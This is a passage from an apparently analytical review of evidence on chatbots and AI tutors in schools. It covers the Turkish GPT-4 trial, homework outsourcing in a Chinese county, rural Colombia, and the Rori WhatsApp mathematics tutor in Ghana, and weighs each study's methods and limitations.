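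Bastani and colleagues could not observe what students were thinking, but they tested another explanation, that the chatbot's mistakes had misled students. When the chatbot tended to use a wrong method on a practice problem, students scored lower on that problem but not detectably lower on the matching exam problem. If the chatbot's mistakes were the main cause, those exam scores should have been especially low. High-school students should find arithmetic errors easier to catch than wrong methods, yet both hurt practice scores about equally. These results suggest that students copied answers without reading the working. There was weaker evidence that the effect of arithmetic errors carried over to the exam.

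If copying is the main problem, a more accurate chatbot will not solve it. GPT-4 was one of the best models available at the time of the trial, as the newsletter Forked Lightning points out, and newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. With a newer model, the plain chatbot group would probably have scored higher on practice problems but no better on the exam. Students might even check its answers less, because they would rarely find an error.

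AI tools without guardrails do not always reduce learning. In the Middlebury College experiment, access to AI raised students' later unaided scores. Contractor and Reyes found that students with access spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information, which probably taught them about the topic. In the Turkish practice sessions, students were supposed to learn by solving problems, but the chatbot could solve the problems for them.

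### Gaming the system

Students took shortcuts with educational software long before chatbots. Baker's *Gaming the System* traces the first report to 1973, when students received computer lessons by teletype. The usual methods are asking for hints until the software gives the answer, or entering 1, 2, 3, 4 until one is right.

Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004), in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, measured how gaming the software related to learning. They observed 70 students aged about 12 to 14, in two US schools, using a mathematics tutor for two class periods. Observers watched one student at a time for 20 seconds, recording what each was doing. They saw 24 percent of students gaming the software at least once. Gaming took up only 3 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for chatting about other things, but it was the only off-task behaviour with a statistically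 significant link to lower scores on the test afterwards.

The eight students who gamed most all knew very little at the start, so the researchers compared them with 24 others who started equally low but never gamed. The eight scored 44 percent on the final test, and the others scored 68 percent. With so few students, the gap could be due to chance. Differences in motivation may also explain some of it, since the students chose whether to game.

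Baker, Walonoski and colleagues (2008), in *Why Students Engage in "Gaming the System" Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments*, report that 10 to 40 percent of students game such software. In the Turkish trial, between about half and two-thirds of opening messages to the plain chatbot repeated the question or asked for the answer, depending on the session. The first figure counts students and the second counts messages, so the comparison is rough, but shortcuts seem to have been more common with the chatbot. They were also easier, since a student needed only to send one message, not exploit a loophole.

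Supervision may not help much. Baker recalls that when a teacher told a student to stop gaming, the student usually started again as soon as the teacher walked away. A teacher with 60 students would be even less able to prevent it, which is an argument for building the limits into the software.

### Why the tutor did not raise exam scores

Students with the tutor scored 64.5 in practice and 31.7 on a similar exam soon afterwards. The guardrails prevented the harm, but the successful practice produced no detectable gain over a textbook. A small gain is still possible, because the margin of error around the tutor's effect runs from a loss of about 0.11 SD to a gain of about 0.08 SD. That range excludes a gain close to the 0.22 SD that Mindspark added in mathematics in Rajasthan, though students there had 18 months of lessons rather than four sessions.

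The tutor may still have helped too much. GPT-4 could give the next step when a student got stuck, so one who kept getting stuck could finish a problem without ever choosing a step. Students in the textbook group may also have learned more than their low practice scores suggest, by searching their notes for a similar example and trying to adapt it. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations.

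The trial also does not isolate the effect of withholding answers, because the tutor had the teachers' solutions and notes on common errors as well. Without them, GPT-4 would probably have given hints towards many wrong answers. A ministry can reuse the general instructions for every problem at no charge, but somebody has to write and check the notes for each one, which adds to the cost. More accurate models may reduce that work.

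Co-author Alp Sungu said in an interview for *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) that the harm had surprised him and that the team had tested only "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering". Developers can also train a model to teach, instead of only prompting it. Hamsa and Osbert Bastani have since also worked on choosing which problem a student should try next.

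*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this addition in a five-month programming course at ten high schools in Taipei. Every student had a chatbot instructed to withhold answers until the student had made a substantial effort. Students could not copy and paste, and had to solve each problem before moving on. A lottery assigned some students to a fixed order of problems, from easy to hard. For the rest, an algorithm chose each problem's difficulty by estimating what the student knew from signs such as how many serious attempts the student had needed on earlier problems and whether the student questioned the chatbot to understand the problem or just to get the answer.

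The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 participants, leaving out those who dropped out or were flagged for cheating, among others. Students with the adaptive order scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam without AI. The trial shows that a chatbot with guardrails can teach more when the software also chooses suitable problems, but not whether such a chatbot is better than a textbook, because all the students had the chatbot. However, de Barros and Ganimian found no average gain from matching exercises to students' levels in Rajasthan.

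### A well-equipped school

Turkey is a middle-income country, and the school was well off even by Turkish standards. Seventy-seven percent of students had two parents with college degrees, and 62 percent had a private tutor. No class had more than 26 students. The researchers bought 52 laptops, hired two IT specialists to support every session, and brought spare batteries and portable internet connections. A former head of the school's mathematics department, also a co-author, led the writing of the problems.

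Few low-resource schools could provide any of this, and the results might be better or worse there. A tutor with guardrails might help more where students have nobody else to ask. A plain chatbot might do more harm where students have no private tutor to make up for it, although in the Turkish school, students with private tutors were not significantly better protected. Joseph South, an education-technology official interviewed in Straight Arrow's *Is AI helping students learn*, says that students in schools with fewer resources tend to use technology more passively. If so, they may also be more likely to copy answers.

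Other experiments don't do much to answer this question. Fesler and colleagues searched 818 papers on AI in education, collected up to October 2025, and found only 14 with strong causal evidence about students. Seven of those took place in high schools, in Turkey, Brazil and western Europe, and none in a low-income country.

The Turkish trial was also short. Students took each exam without AI, but in the same 90-minute session as the practice, so the results cannot show whether the deficit would fade after a few weeks or grow over years of use. Studies of unsupervised chatbots in China and Colombia come closer to answering that question.

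### Guidance for students in Chile

Schools cannot put guardrails on the chatbots students already use, but they can advise students on how to use them. In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) tested such advice at a selective Chilean university. He built a study assistant within ChatGPT from ten semesters of materials for an econometrics course, and all students could use it for free. He then ran two experiments by email with mostly the same students.

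Before the midterm exam, a randomly chosen third of the students received three emails encouraging them to use the assistant. The share who used it rose by 11 percentage points, from 51 percent, but midterm scores rose by only 0.05 SD, which was not statistically significant.

Before the final exam, Gallegos held a new lottery and sent about half of the students three emails on how to study with the assistant, each with a prompt to paste in. With one, students could ask the assistant to act as a tutor, pose three diagnostic questions, guide them step by step without giving the final answer, and finish with a similar exercise for them to solve alone. With another, they could ask for practice questions without solutions, then have the assistant correct their answers. With the last, they could ask the assistant to solve an exercise and then identify which part of its own answer might be wrong.

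These emails raised final exam scores by about 0.22 SD, and the pass rate rose by 13 percentage points, from 65 percent. Among business students, whose exam had two parts, the gain came from written answers, with no detectable change in multiple-choice scores. More students also reported using the assistant as a tutor. Use of the assistant rose by 11 points, as it had before the midterm, so greater use alone probably does not explain the better scores. Gallegos notes in J-PAL's *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning* that the emails needed no paid licences or special equipment.

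The contrast between the two experiments is weaker than it looks. The midterm estimate is so imprecise that the encouragement emails could also have had an effect of 0.22 SD. Students had more at stake in the final exam and may have studied harder regardless of the emails. The guidance emails came from the course coordinators and named topics to practise, such as the Gauss–Markov assumptions and probit models, so some students may have benefited from knowing what to revise. The Gallegos (2025) version of the trial's registry entry describes only the encouragement emails and the midterm. The March 2026 version, *Teaching Econometrics with AI*, includes the guidance experiment and describes it in the past tense.

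The participants were university students, and 74 percent of those in the guidance experiment had attended private high schools. They had an important exam within two days and could stop using the prompts whenever they liked. A thirteen-year-old who wants to finish homework quickly has much less reason to paste in an instruction that makes the work harder.

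## Unsupervised chatbots in a Chinese county and rural Colombia

Most students who use AI for schoolwork choose a general chatbot themselves and use it at home, where no teacher can see what they ask. The largest study of how this affects learning over months and years, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China. After students started using AI, their homework marks rose and their exam scores fell. Teachers in rural Colombia have described the same pattern since Meta put a chatbot into WhatsApp, but their accounts rest only on their own observations.

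### A county with 30 months of records

The county has more than a million people, a GDP per head of just under $6,000 a year, and classes of 50 to 60 students. It is better equipped than many low-resource settings, because students collect and submit their weekend homework on a digital platform, which records each assignment's score and the time between opening and submitting it. Schools also hold monthly closed-book exams in seven subjects in the lower grades and nine in the upper. The local education bureau gave the researchers 30 months of exam results and 20 months of homework records.

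In late June 2025, the bureau surveyed about 90 percent of the county's secondary students on their use of AI, mostly missing those in remote rural areas. About 80 percent said they used generative AI, up from almost none in 2022. The Chinese chatbots Doubao and DeepSeek were among the most popular. The researchers needed to know when each student had started using AI, so teachers told students to look up the date they had registered for an app.

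### Comparing students who started at different times

Nobody assigned these students to use AI by lottery. Strömberg and colleagues relied instead on staggered adoption, which means that students started in different months. For each starting month, they compared the change in the new users' scores with the change over the same period among students who never used AI:

effect = (users' score after − users' score before) − (non-users' score after − non-users' score before)

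The researchers rescaled all scores so that 100 is the average for students not using AI. Suppose students who start in October average 100 in September and 81 in March, while non-users go from 100 to 99. Users lost 19 points and non-users lost 1, so the estimated effect is a loss of 18 points. Subtracting the non-users' change removes the effect of anything that changed everyone's scores, such as a hard exam in March. The researchers repeated this for every starting month and averaged the results. If scores fall after October for students who started then, and after January for those who started in January, no single event in the county can explain both falls.

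The method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without AI the users' scores would have changed by as much as the non-users' scores did. Nobody can check that directly, but in the ten months before the users started using AI, their scores followed the same trend as the non-users' scores and differed from them by only about 0.2 percent.

### Better homework and worse exams

Six to ten months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18 percent higher than they would have been without it. The average time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. Their monthly exam scores were 20 percent lower, or 1.4 standard deviations.

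The exam loss built up over about six months and then levelled off. Strömberg and colleagues think students needed time to learn how to get homework done with a chatbot, and that gaps in their knowledge added up. In the Turkish experiment, where the chatbot already had the practice problems, the loss appeared within a single session.

The county's students also take two high-stakes entrance exams, the Zhongkao at the end of grade 9 for high school placement and the Gaokao at the end of grade 12 for university admission. In June 2025, AI users scored only 5 to 7 percent lower on these exams on average, but students who had started using AI at least two years earlier scored 24 percent lower on the Zhongkao and 18 percent lower on the Gaokao.

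The losses appeared later on these exams because the exams cover several years of lessons. A monthly exam mostly tests what teachers have just taught, so a student who copies this month's homework soon loses marks. A ninth-grader who started using AI in January 2025 had copied homework for at most one of the six semesters before the Zhongkao, and may have learned the other five semesters' material properly. A student who started in grade 7 may have practised very little of the material. A trial of a few weeks would therefore miss most of the effect on a cumulative exam.

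The county was also slow to see the problem because most users had started recently. The researchers estimate that AI lowered the county's average exam score by only 3.4 percent over the first two school years, but that the drop had reached 9.9 percent by June 2025. Individual teachers also had little reason for alarm, because most of them see a student's marks in only one subject, where drops of 20 percent happen fairly often without AI.

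### Homework outsourcing

Students who did not use AI rarely finished an assignment in under 50 minutes, but 81 percent of those who had used it for more than five months did. Their homework marks were high, about what chatbots themselves score on such questions, but their exam marks were very low. Strömberg and colleagues call this homework outsourcing, and they classify students who finish in under 45 minutes as outsourcing fully. Half of the longer-term users finished that quickly.

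An incorrect version of the one-half figure has spread. *The 50 Percent Problem*, an August 2026 essay on the study, reported that about half of all students fully outsourced their work to AI. An edited version published a month later, *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (Riley, 2026), corrected this to half of AI users after five months. A fifth of students did not use AI at all, so the share of all students was at most about 40 percent.

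Some AI users still spent 50 to 65 minutes on each assignment. They did about as well on exams as non-users who spent the same time, and better on homework. Before they started using AI, their exam scores were close to average, so they were not simply the strongest students. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* concludes from this group that AI does harm mainly when it replaces a student's own thinking.

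That is a reasonable reading, but the group was small and had chosen to keep working. In an email quoted in *The 50 Percent Problem*, David Strömberg wrote that after more than five months of AI use, only four students still spent over 65 minutes on their homework. The paper also warns against treating the link between homework time and exam scores as causal. Students who keep spending an hour may have stricter parents or be better at studying with a chatbot. Longer compulsory homework might help other students if strict parents are the reason, but if the reason is skill, they would also need to learn how to use the chatbot well.

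Exam scores fell by 20 percent, which is more than the lost homework time can explain by itself. Students lost between 2.2 and 2.8 hours a week, or 5 to 6 percent of their total study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that solving problems teaches more per hour than other kinds of study. Students who copied their weekend homework probably also copied smaller tasks during the week, and may have followed later lessons less well because they had not practised the earlier material.

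Records from the United States support part of this account. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, analysed 3.2 million records from ALEKS, a mathematics program sold by their employer, McGraw Hill. They compared word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that students must solve on an interactive graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time high-school students spent on the word problems fell by 31 percent, close to the 30 percent fall in China. It fell by only 9 percent among middle-school students and did not detectably change in grade 5. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto conclude that students also built less knowledge. Their evidence does not rely on students to report when they started using AI.

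### Homework marks that point the wrong way

Among the county's non-users, students with better homework marks also did better on exams. Among AI users with above-average homework marks, those with higher marks did worse on exams. In this range, a very good mark mostly indicated that the student had copied. Users with an average homework score of 100 spent about 62 minutes on an assignment, while those with a score of 120 spent about 43.

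Homework marks had therefore become misleading for some purposes. A teacher who used them to choose students for extra help would have missed many of those furthest behind. Parents would have seen their child finish sooner and get better marks, and would probably have been pleased.

Evidence from US universities is mixed. The Decoder describes a study of more than 500,000 grades at the University of California, Berkeley, in which the share of top grades in courses heavy on writing and programming rose by 13 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. The rise was concentrated in unsupervised homework. But *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found only small changes in grades. In courses that relied on take-home work, students' pre-college test scores were about as closely related to their grades as they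 had been before ChatGPT. Even before its release, instructors there had begun moving away from assessments that AI can complete, which may have limited its effect on grades. A school where homework counts for a lot and few teachers have time to redesign it is probably closer to the Chinese case.

### Which students and subjects lost most

The table shows the estimated change in monthly exam scores six to ten months after students started using AI.

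| Subject or group | Change in exam score |
|---|---|
| Social sciences, including politics and geography | −27% |
| Mathematics and science | −22% |
| English | −17% |
| Chinese | −9% |
| Lower secondary (grades 7 to 9) | −24% |
| Upper secondary (grades 10 to 12) | −17% |
| Top third of students before AI | −24% |
| Bottom third of students before AI | −16% |
| Boys | −22% |
| Girls | −18% |
| Up to one hour of AI use a week | −5% |
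| Five hours or more a week | −30% |

Teachers told the researchers that older students had more supervised work and faced tighter limits on AI, which may be why they lost less. Boys lost more than girls mainly because they used AI for more hours. Strong students may have lost most because they had been learning more from their homework. The gap between strong and weak students narrowed because the strong ones got worse, so a ministry that tracked only that gap would have recorded an improvement.

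Sixty-six percent of students reported using AI for mathematics, but only 30 to 40 percent for social sciences such as politics and geography. So at most half of AI users used it for social sciences, yet users as a whole lost 27 percent in those subjects. If copying homework in the same subject were the only cause, the students who copied would have had to lose more than half their marks. Either many students did not report all their use, or something else also lowered their scores, such as less effort at school in general.

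### Doubts about the cause and the size

Students reported their own starting dates, sometimes years later. Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, lists this among the study's limitations, along with the indirect measure of homework time and the limited information about exam quality. Strömberg and colleagues reply that if the reported dates were too late, scores would have started falling before them, and they did not. They add that if the dates were too early, the loss would seem to build up more slowly than it really did, but its final size would be the same.

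This reply does not cover the earliest dates. The researchers estimate a loss of about 25 percent in early 2023 for students who said they had started five months earlier, in September or October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and students in mainland China could reach it only by getting around a ban. Doubao came out in August 2023. These students may have misremembered, or counted older homework apps that find answers from a photo of the question. Either way, their lower scores are hard to attribute to chatbots.

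The same problem affects the best-known figures in the study. The losses of 18 and 24 percent on the entrance exams come from students who had used AI for at least two years. They must have started by June 2023, before Doubao existed and when few students in the county used AI. The researchers also had only one or two entrance-exam scores per student, so they could not check whether users and non-users had followed similar trends before the users adopted AI, as they did for the monthly exams. The delay in the entrance-exam losses makes sense, but their size is much less certain than that of the monthly losses.

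Another possibility is that family crises both led students to start using AI and hurt their schoolwork. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes gives the example of parents leaving to work elsewhere in China, since the children they leave behind often do much worse at school. Strömberg and colleagues answer that such crises should also have lowered the scores of students who did not use AI, especially in 2022 and 2023, when hardly anyone used it. Only five non-users in the sample had scores that fell by 20 percent or more over six months. Demombynes accepts that crises cannot be the main explanation, but thinks the true effect of AI could be somewhat smaller than the estimate.

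The researchers also found that users and non-users had similar family backgrounds. This is only weak evidence that their incomes were similar, because the income records look unreliable. They show about three-quarters of families earning less than 1,000 yuan (roughly $140) a month, in a county where GDP per head is nearly $500 a month.

On exams that were the same across the county, users' scores fell by about 23 percent, slightly more than on exams set by their own teachers. This suggests that the drop was not caused by any changes teachers made to their exams as more students used AI. Non-users in classes with many AI users did no worse than other non-users, so there was no sign that the users were holding their classmates back.

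The size of the effect is the hardest part to accept. Demombynes points out that the 1.4 SD loss is more than four times the 0.31 SD gain from a well-known chatbot programme in Nigeria. Part of the difference arises because the researchers divided the loss by the spread of students' average marks across all subjects. That spread is narrower than the spread in any one subject, because a student's good and bad subjects partly cancel out. In mathematics alone, the loss was 0.84 SD.

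That is still very large. Strömberg and colleagues note that the 20 percent loss they found is similar to the 17 percent loss in Turkey, but the Turkish loss was about 0.2 SD, a quarter of the Chinese loss in mathematics. Some of the gap may arise because the monthly exams test recent lessons, so a student who has practised none of the month's material can do very badly without having forgotten anything learned earlier. By the conversion to years of schooling described earlier, 0.84 SD would equal at least four years, more than any student could lose in six months.

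The estimate for students who started in January 2025 is probably the best guide for schools today. DeepSeek and an upgraded Doubao were easy to get by then, and these students had to remember back only five months. Their exam scores were about 16 percent lower by June. That loss is smaller than the headline figure but would still be serious for any school.

### Whether the loss becomes permanent

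A student who gets high marks with a chatbot and low marks without one fits the usual description of dependence. But the estimated loss for students who said they had started in October 2022 shrank from about 25 percent in early 2023 to about 16 percent in June 2025, when it should have grown if dependence deepened with every month of use. Students or teachers may have adapted, though this group is a poor test because its starting dates are doubtful.

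The researchers counted students as users from the month they started, even if they later stopped, so the results cannot show whether students who give up the chatbot catch up again. A student could probably make up a few months of missed practice, but one who has missed two years of algebra may no longer be able to follow the lessons, and a teacher keeping pace with the textbook in a class of 50 has little time to go back over earlier material.

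### A chatbot inside WhatsApp

Most of the Chinese students used chatbot apps that they had to download and register for. In Latin America, Meta began adding chatbots to WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram in July 2024, whether or not users wanted them. Some mobile data plans favoured those apps over the rest of the internet, so a family with little money for data could still have a chatbot on its phone.

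The Colombian account comes from a report by the news outlet Rest of World, which Scroll.in republished. At José Gregorio Salas Rural High School, which serves farming and cattle-ranching families, teachers noticed homework with sophisticated vocabulary and arguments that neither they nor the textbooks had taught. They also said more students were failing exams. One teacher, Intencipa, said students use AI for any homework because it is easier.

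The teachers' testimony cannot show how much of the change was due to AI, because they did not compare students who used the chatbot with those who did not. Exams may have become harder, or classes weaker, for other reasons. Colombian students were also already struggling before Meta's chatbot arrived. The Bogotá Post's *The falling tower of PISA* reports that only 29 percent reached the minimum level in mathematics in PISA 2022, an international test of 15-year-olds. Just over half of Colombian students finish high school, according to Privacy International's *Meta brought AI to rural Colombia. Now students are failing exams*.

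Still, teachers who know their students' writing are well placed to notice when homework stops sounding like them, and their accounts match the Chinese records. The Colombian case also suggests that AI can cause problems in a school that has bought no software and owns no computers. Demombynes warns that losses from such unplanned use could outweigh the gains from tutors that governments and charities design carefully.

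### Teachers' responses

Some Colombian teachers have replaced take-home work with oral or handwritten exams, and others check homework with plagiarism detectors. Privacy International reports that some have abolished homework so that students do all their work in front of a teacher. The Decoder notes that Andrej Karpathy, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, has also argued for moving most grading into the classroom.

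These measures make marks more trustworthy but require time that low-resource schools rarely have. In a class of 50, a five-minute oral exam for each student takes more than four hours. Abolishing homework stops the copying but also takes practice away from students who were doing the work themselves. In the Chinese county, homework took seven to nine hours a week, and a school that dropped it would have to fit some of those hours into the timetable.

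Strömberg and colleagues recommend telling students about the long-term cost of outsourcing, giving more weight to closed-book exams, and having parents and teachers monitor homework time instead of marks. Homework time was a useful signal in the county because nobody graded students on it. If teachers began to reward it, a student could copy the answers in 20 minutes and leave the assignment open for another 40 before submitting it.

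## A WhatsApp mathematics tutor in Ghana

Rori is a WhatsApp mathematics tutor made by Rising Academies, a school network that works in several African countries. People wrote its lessons in advance, and it shows a worked solution only after a student has given two wrong answers. In a trial in 11 of the network's schools in Ghana, students who used Rori for an hour a week improved more than twice as much on a mathematics test as students who did not. The tutor, the extra hour of mathematics and the supervision could each have contributed to that gain, and researchers have set out to repeat the result in schools outside the network.

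### How a lesson works

*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 90 percent of West Africans own a mobile phone and live within reach of a 3G network, but fewer than 20 percent have a home computer and a robust internet connection. Text messages also use much less data than video. In Anthropic's *Rising Academies’ chatbot tutors reach 150,000+ students across Sub-Saharan Africa with Claude*, Owen Henkel says that people often buy data in small amounts, perhaps a gigabyte for a dollar, and that many cannot use an app store because they have no credit card.

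A new student takes a diagnostic test, which Rori uses to choose a starting point among several hundred short lessons. The lessons follow the Global Proficiency Framework, an international list of mathematics skills for grades 1 to 9. Each lesson has a brief explanation and ten practice questions of equal difficulty.

*Learning to Love LLMs for Answer Interpretation* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one of Rori's questions, in which students fill in the missing number in 1/5 × 2/3 = _/15. The answer is 2, the product of the top numbers. A student who types 30 gets a hint and another try. If the second answer is also wrong, Rori shows the worked solution and moves on to the next question.

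A student can therefore see a solution by typing two wrong numbers, much as students gamed older software. But the solution comes after both tries are used, so the student can't submit it as an answer and has to apply the method to new numbers in the next question.

Rori also estimates whether the student knows the skill, using a method called Bayesian knowledge tracing. After a correct answer, the estimate changes like this:

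new estimate = p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

Here p is the earlier estimate, s is the chance that a student who knows the skill answers wrong, and g is the chance that one who doesn't know it guesses right. The program then raises the estimate slightly, because the student may have learned something from the attempt. In their 2025 analysis, Henkel and colleagues started p at 40 percent and set s and g at about 30 percent each. With those values, one correct answer raises the estimate to 63 percent, and three in a row raise it to 91 percent, just above their threshold for mastery. If a student struggles or finds a lesson too easy, Rori suggests a different one.

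### What the language model does

Students type their answers on a phone, and many type more than a number. For the fraction question, one wrote "is 2", which Rori accepted. Another wrote 2/15, which Rori marked wrong but the teachers who reviewed the answers counted as correct. A third wrote that they were still working on it.

In early 2024, Rori graded answers mainly with rules for processing text. About 1 percent of its decisions rejected a correct answer, and none accepted a wrong one. A wrong rejection can give a student more practice on a skill they have already mastered. In the example above, if Rori wrongly rejects the last of three correct answers, its estimate falls to 66 percent instead of rising to 91. In the 2025 paper's experiment, rule-based grading misjudged mastery in 6.9 percent of cases, compared with 2.6 percent for GPT-4 instructed to reason step by step. In one error,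 GPT-4 misread the place value of the 7 in 4,170,348 and rejected a correct answer.

Rori now uses Anthropic's Claude models to interpret answers, respond to off-topic questions and talk with students about their attitudes to learning. These conversations first used GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model. *Safe Generative Chats in a WhatsApp Intelligent Tutoring System* (Levonian and Henkel, 2024) describes how the model explained that ability grows with practice, as a muscle does with exercise, and asked which topic the student found hard. In a conversation included in *Rori* (Aggarwal, 2024), a student chose simultaneous equations.

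Students first tried these conversations in class in December 2023, more than three months after the Ghana trial ended. Henkel and colleagues list language models among Rori's methods in their account of the trial, but the students mostly used scripted practice at their own level. In that respect, Rori was closer to Mindspark than to the GPT-4 tutor in Turkey, and the trial provides little evidence about tutors that write their own explanations.

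### An hour a week in the network's own schools

Henkel and colleagues assigned whole schools by lottery, because they could not divide students within a school. Five of the 11 schools got Rori. All 11 belonged to Rising Academies and were similar in location, students and teaching methods. Both groups kept their normal mathematics lessons. Students in the Rori schools also used it on phones for two 30-minute sessions a week, with a teacher in the room, during time set aside for study hall or extracurricular activities.

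The researchers tested students in February and August 2023 with the same 35 questions, which covered arithmetic and algebra from grades 3 to 5. Students took the tests without Rori. The table shows the average number of correct answers among those who took both.

| | Schools without Rori | Schools with Rori |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 20.2 | 20.3 |
| August 2023 | 22.3 | 25.4 |
| Gain | 2.1 | 5.1 |

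Students with Rori gained 3.0 more points than students without it. This is an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is about 8.2 points. Students without Rori gained 2.1 points over most of a school year, so the extra gain was about 1.4 times their progress.

This comparison somewhat overstates Rori's benefit. The questions stopped at grade 5, but some students were in grade 8. An eighth-grader who used Rori to fill gaps from grade 4 could show that progress on the test, but one who learned eighth-grade algebra in class could not. Some strong students may also have had little room to improve. In an interview with Fischer (2025), *5 Questions With The Developers Of The Math Chatbot Rori*, Hannah Horne-Robinson of Rising Academies, a co-author of the trial, says the team learned to take more care over questions that are too easy or too hard for part of the group.

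The evaluation was not independent. Rising Academies staff entered the test data, and Anthropic's case study describes Henkel, the paper's lead author, as a product manager at Rising Academies. The study had no delayed test, so nobody knows how much of the gain lasted.

Aggarwal, the network's chief technology officer, writes that students in a randomised trial of Rori outscored their peers by 11 percentage points, but does not name the trial. If it is this one, the published averages give a gap of only about 9 points.

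### Why 1,000 students became 500

The summary of the paper's first version gives a sample of about 1,000 students and an effect of 0.37 SD, while that of the revised version, *Effective and scalable math support*, gives about 500 students and 0.36 SD. The first version's results section already has 0.36, so the result did not change. The earlier sample figure includes everyone in the participating grades, while the revised figure covers roughly the students whose scores the researchers could compare.

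Of those roughly 1,000 students, 850 took the February test. The 213 ninth-graders among them missed the August test because they had finished normal classes and were preparing for national exams. About 160 others missed it, mostly because of irregular attendance, which left 478 students with both scores.

The students who left could have affected the result. Excluding ninth-graders, about 100 of 336 students (30 percent) in the Rori schools missed the final test, compared with 60 of 301 (20 percent) in the other schools. Those who left had also started with lower scores. Henkel and colleagues point out that they measured each remaining student's improvement, so differences in starting scores should not matter. But the problem remains if the students who left would have improved less than those who stayed.

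Uneven dropout alone could account for up to about half of Rori's effect. This pessimistic estimate assumes that the additional students missing from the Rori schools were the ones who would have improved least. A fair comparison would then remove the same share of students, about 12 percent, from the other group, starting with those who gained least. If gains follow a bell curve, this would raise the other group's average gain from 2.1 to about 3.6 points and reduce Rori's effect to about 0.19 SD. The true reduction is probably smaller.

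The small number of schools also makes the result less certain. The researchers assigned whole schools but calculated statistical significance as if they had assigned each student separately, and reported that a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. The planning documents for a later trial put the share of variation in scores that lies between groups at 9 percent. At that rate, 478 students in 11 schools provide about as much information as 100 students assigned individually, and the probability that a difference this large would arise by chance rises to about 5 percent. Rori probably helped, but the size of the effect is much less certain than the original analysis suggests.

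### The tutor, the extra hour or the supervision

Students with Rori had up to an hour more mathematics each week than the other students. The revised version of the paper calls the programme "extra math instruction". If students at the other schools had spent the same hour on mathematics worksheets, they might have improved as much.

However, extra teaching time alone could not easily explain the result. If the schools taught mathematics for four hours a week and those lessons produced the 2.1-point gain, a fifth hour of equal value would add about half a point. Students with Rori gained an extra 3.0 points. The hour with Rori probably helped more than an ordinary lesson because students practised skills they had missed, which were also the skills on the test. Worksheets at the right level might have the same effect.

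Evidence from elsewhere suggests that extra time or supervision mattered in Ghana. *One Click Away* (2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where students used Khan Academy with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that coached them instead of giving answers. They used it during daily remedial mathematics sessions the schools already held, so the programme did not need to add time. Students assigned to it gained about 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, and the estimate for a full year of active use was 0.14 SD. Other differences, including the tests and how far behind the students were, may also explain why these gains were smaller than Ghana's 0.36 SD. But a ministry that replaces an existing mathematics lesson with Rori should probably expect smaller gains than one that adds an hour.

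More practice does not always help either. *Which Students Benefit from Independent Practice?* (de Barros, Ganimian and Venkatachalam, 2021) studied 4,461 students who already used mathematics software in private schools in seven Indian cities. A lottery decided which students had to complete practice exercises before going on to the next topic. After six months, the exercises had made no difference to their mathematics scores. Because these students already had software lessons, though, they may have needed extra practice less than students in Ghana did.

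Supervision may have been just as important. Horne-Robinson describes videos of students working out answers on paper and asking teachers and the implementation team for help when they were stuck, so some of the teaching came from adults. Rising Academies staff also visited the schools often to make sure the sessions took place. These visits could have had an effect similar to the practice staff's in Uttar Pradesh. But the researchers could not compare well-run sessions with poorly run ones because they did not track how often students used Rori.

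A trial could separate these explanations with three groups of schools. One group would keep its ordinary timetable, one would add a supervised hour of mathematics on paper, and one would add the same supervised hour using Rori. Comparing the paper and Rori groups would isolate the tutor's effect. Liut and Oreopoulos (2026), in *NUMI*, have registered a related trial to measure what AI tutoring adds to well-run computer-assisted learning.

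Henkel and colleagues put the marginal cost of Rori at about $5 per student, compared with about $180 a year for the Mindspark centres in Delhi. Marginal cost is the cost of adding one more student once the software exists. It excludes development, and probably the time of the teachers and the staff who visited schools. If much of the learning gain came from those adults, a ministry that pays only for the software may not get the same result.

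### Repeating the trial in other schools

The University of Ghana and Rising Academies planned a pilot to find out whether other schools could use Rori without close oversight. The earlier trial took place under "rigorous oversight in controlled environments", according to the pilot's registration, *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in poor resource settings* (AEA RCT Registry, 2024). The main question for the pilot was how Rori's effect depended on how closely schools followed the programme.

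The revised plan for the pilot had 17 schools and about 2,531 students in grades 6 to 9. Eight schools belonged to Rising Academies, four were other low-cost private schools and five were public. The pilot is often described as covering 24 schools, which was the number in an earlier plan. The original AEA RCT Registry entry listed 24 schools and a planned 1,440 students, and the researchers revised it in December 2024, a day after it was first published. *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in low-resource settings*, a summary from J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, also gives 24.

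Students were to use Rori for at least an hour a week from February to May 2025. The researchers built cages to store the phones at each school and planned three days of training for mathematics teachers. Adapting their test from TIMSS, an international mathematics and science assessment, addressed one weakness of the earlier trial. But students in the comparison classes went without Rori, so the pilot could not separate the effect of the tutor from the effect of the extra hour.

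The pilot was also too small to confirm the earlier result reliably. The researchers calculated that it had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.488 SD. If Rori's true effect is 0.36 SD, the pilot had only about an even chance of detecting it. A statistically nonsignificant result would therefore be weak evidence that Rori had failed in public schools.

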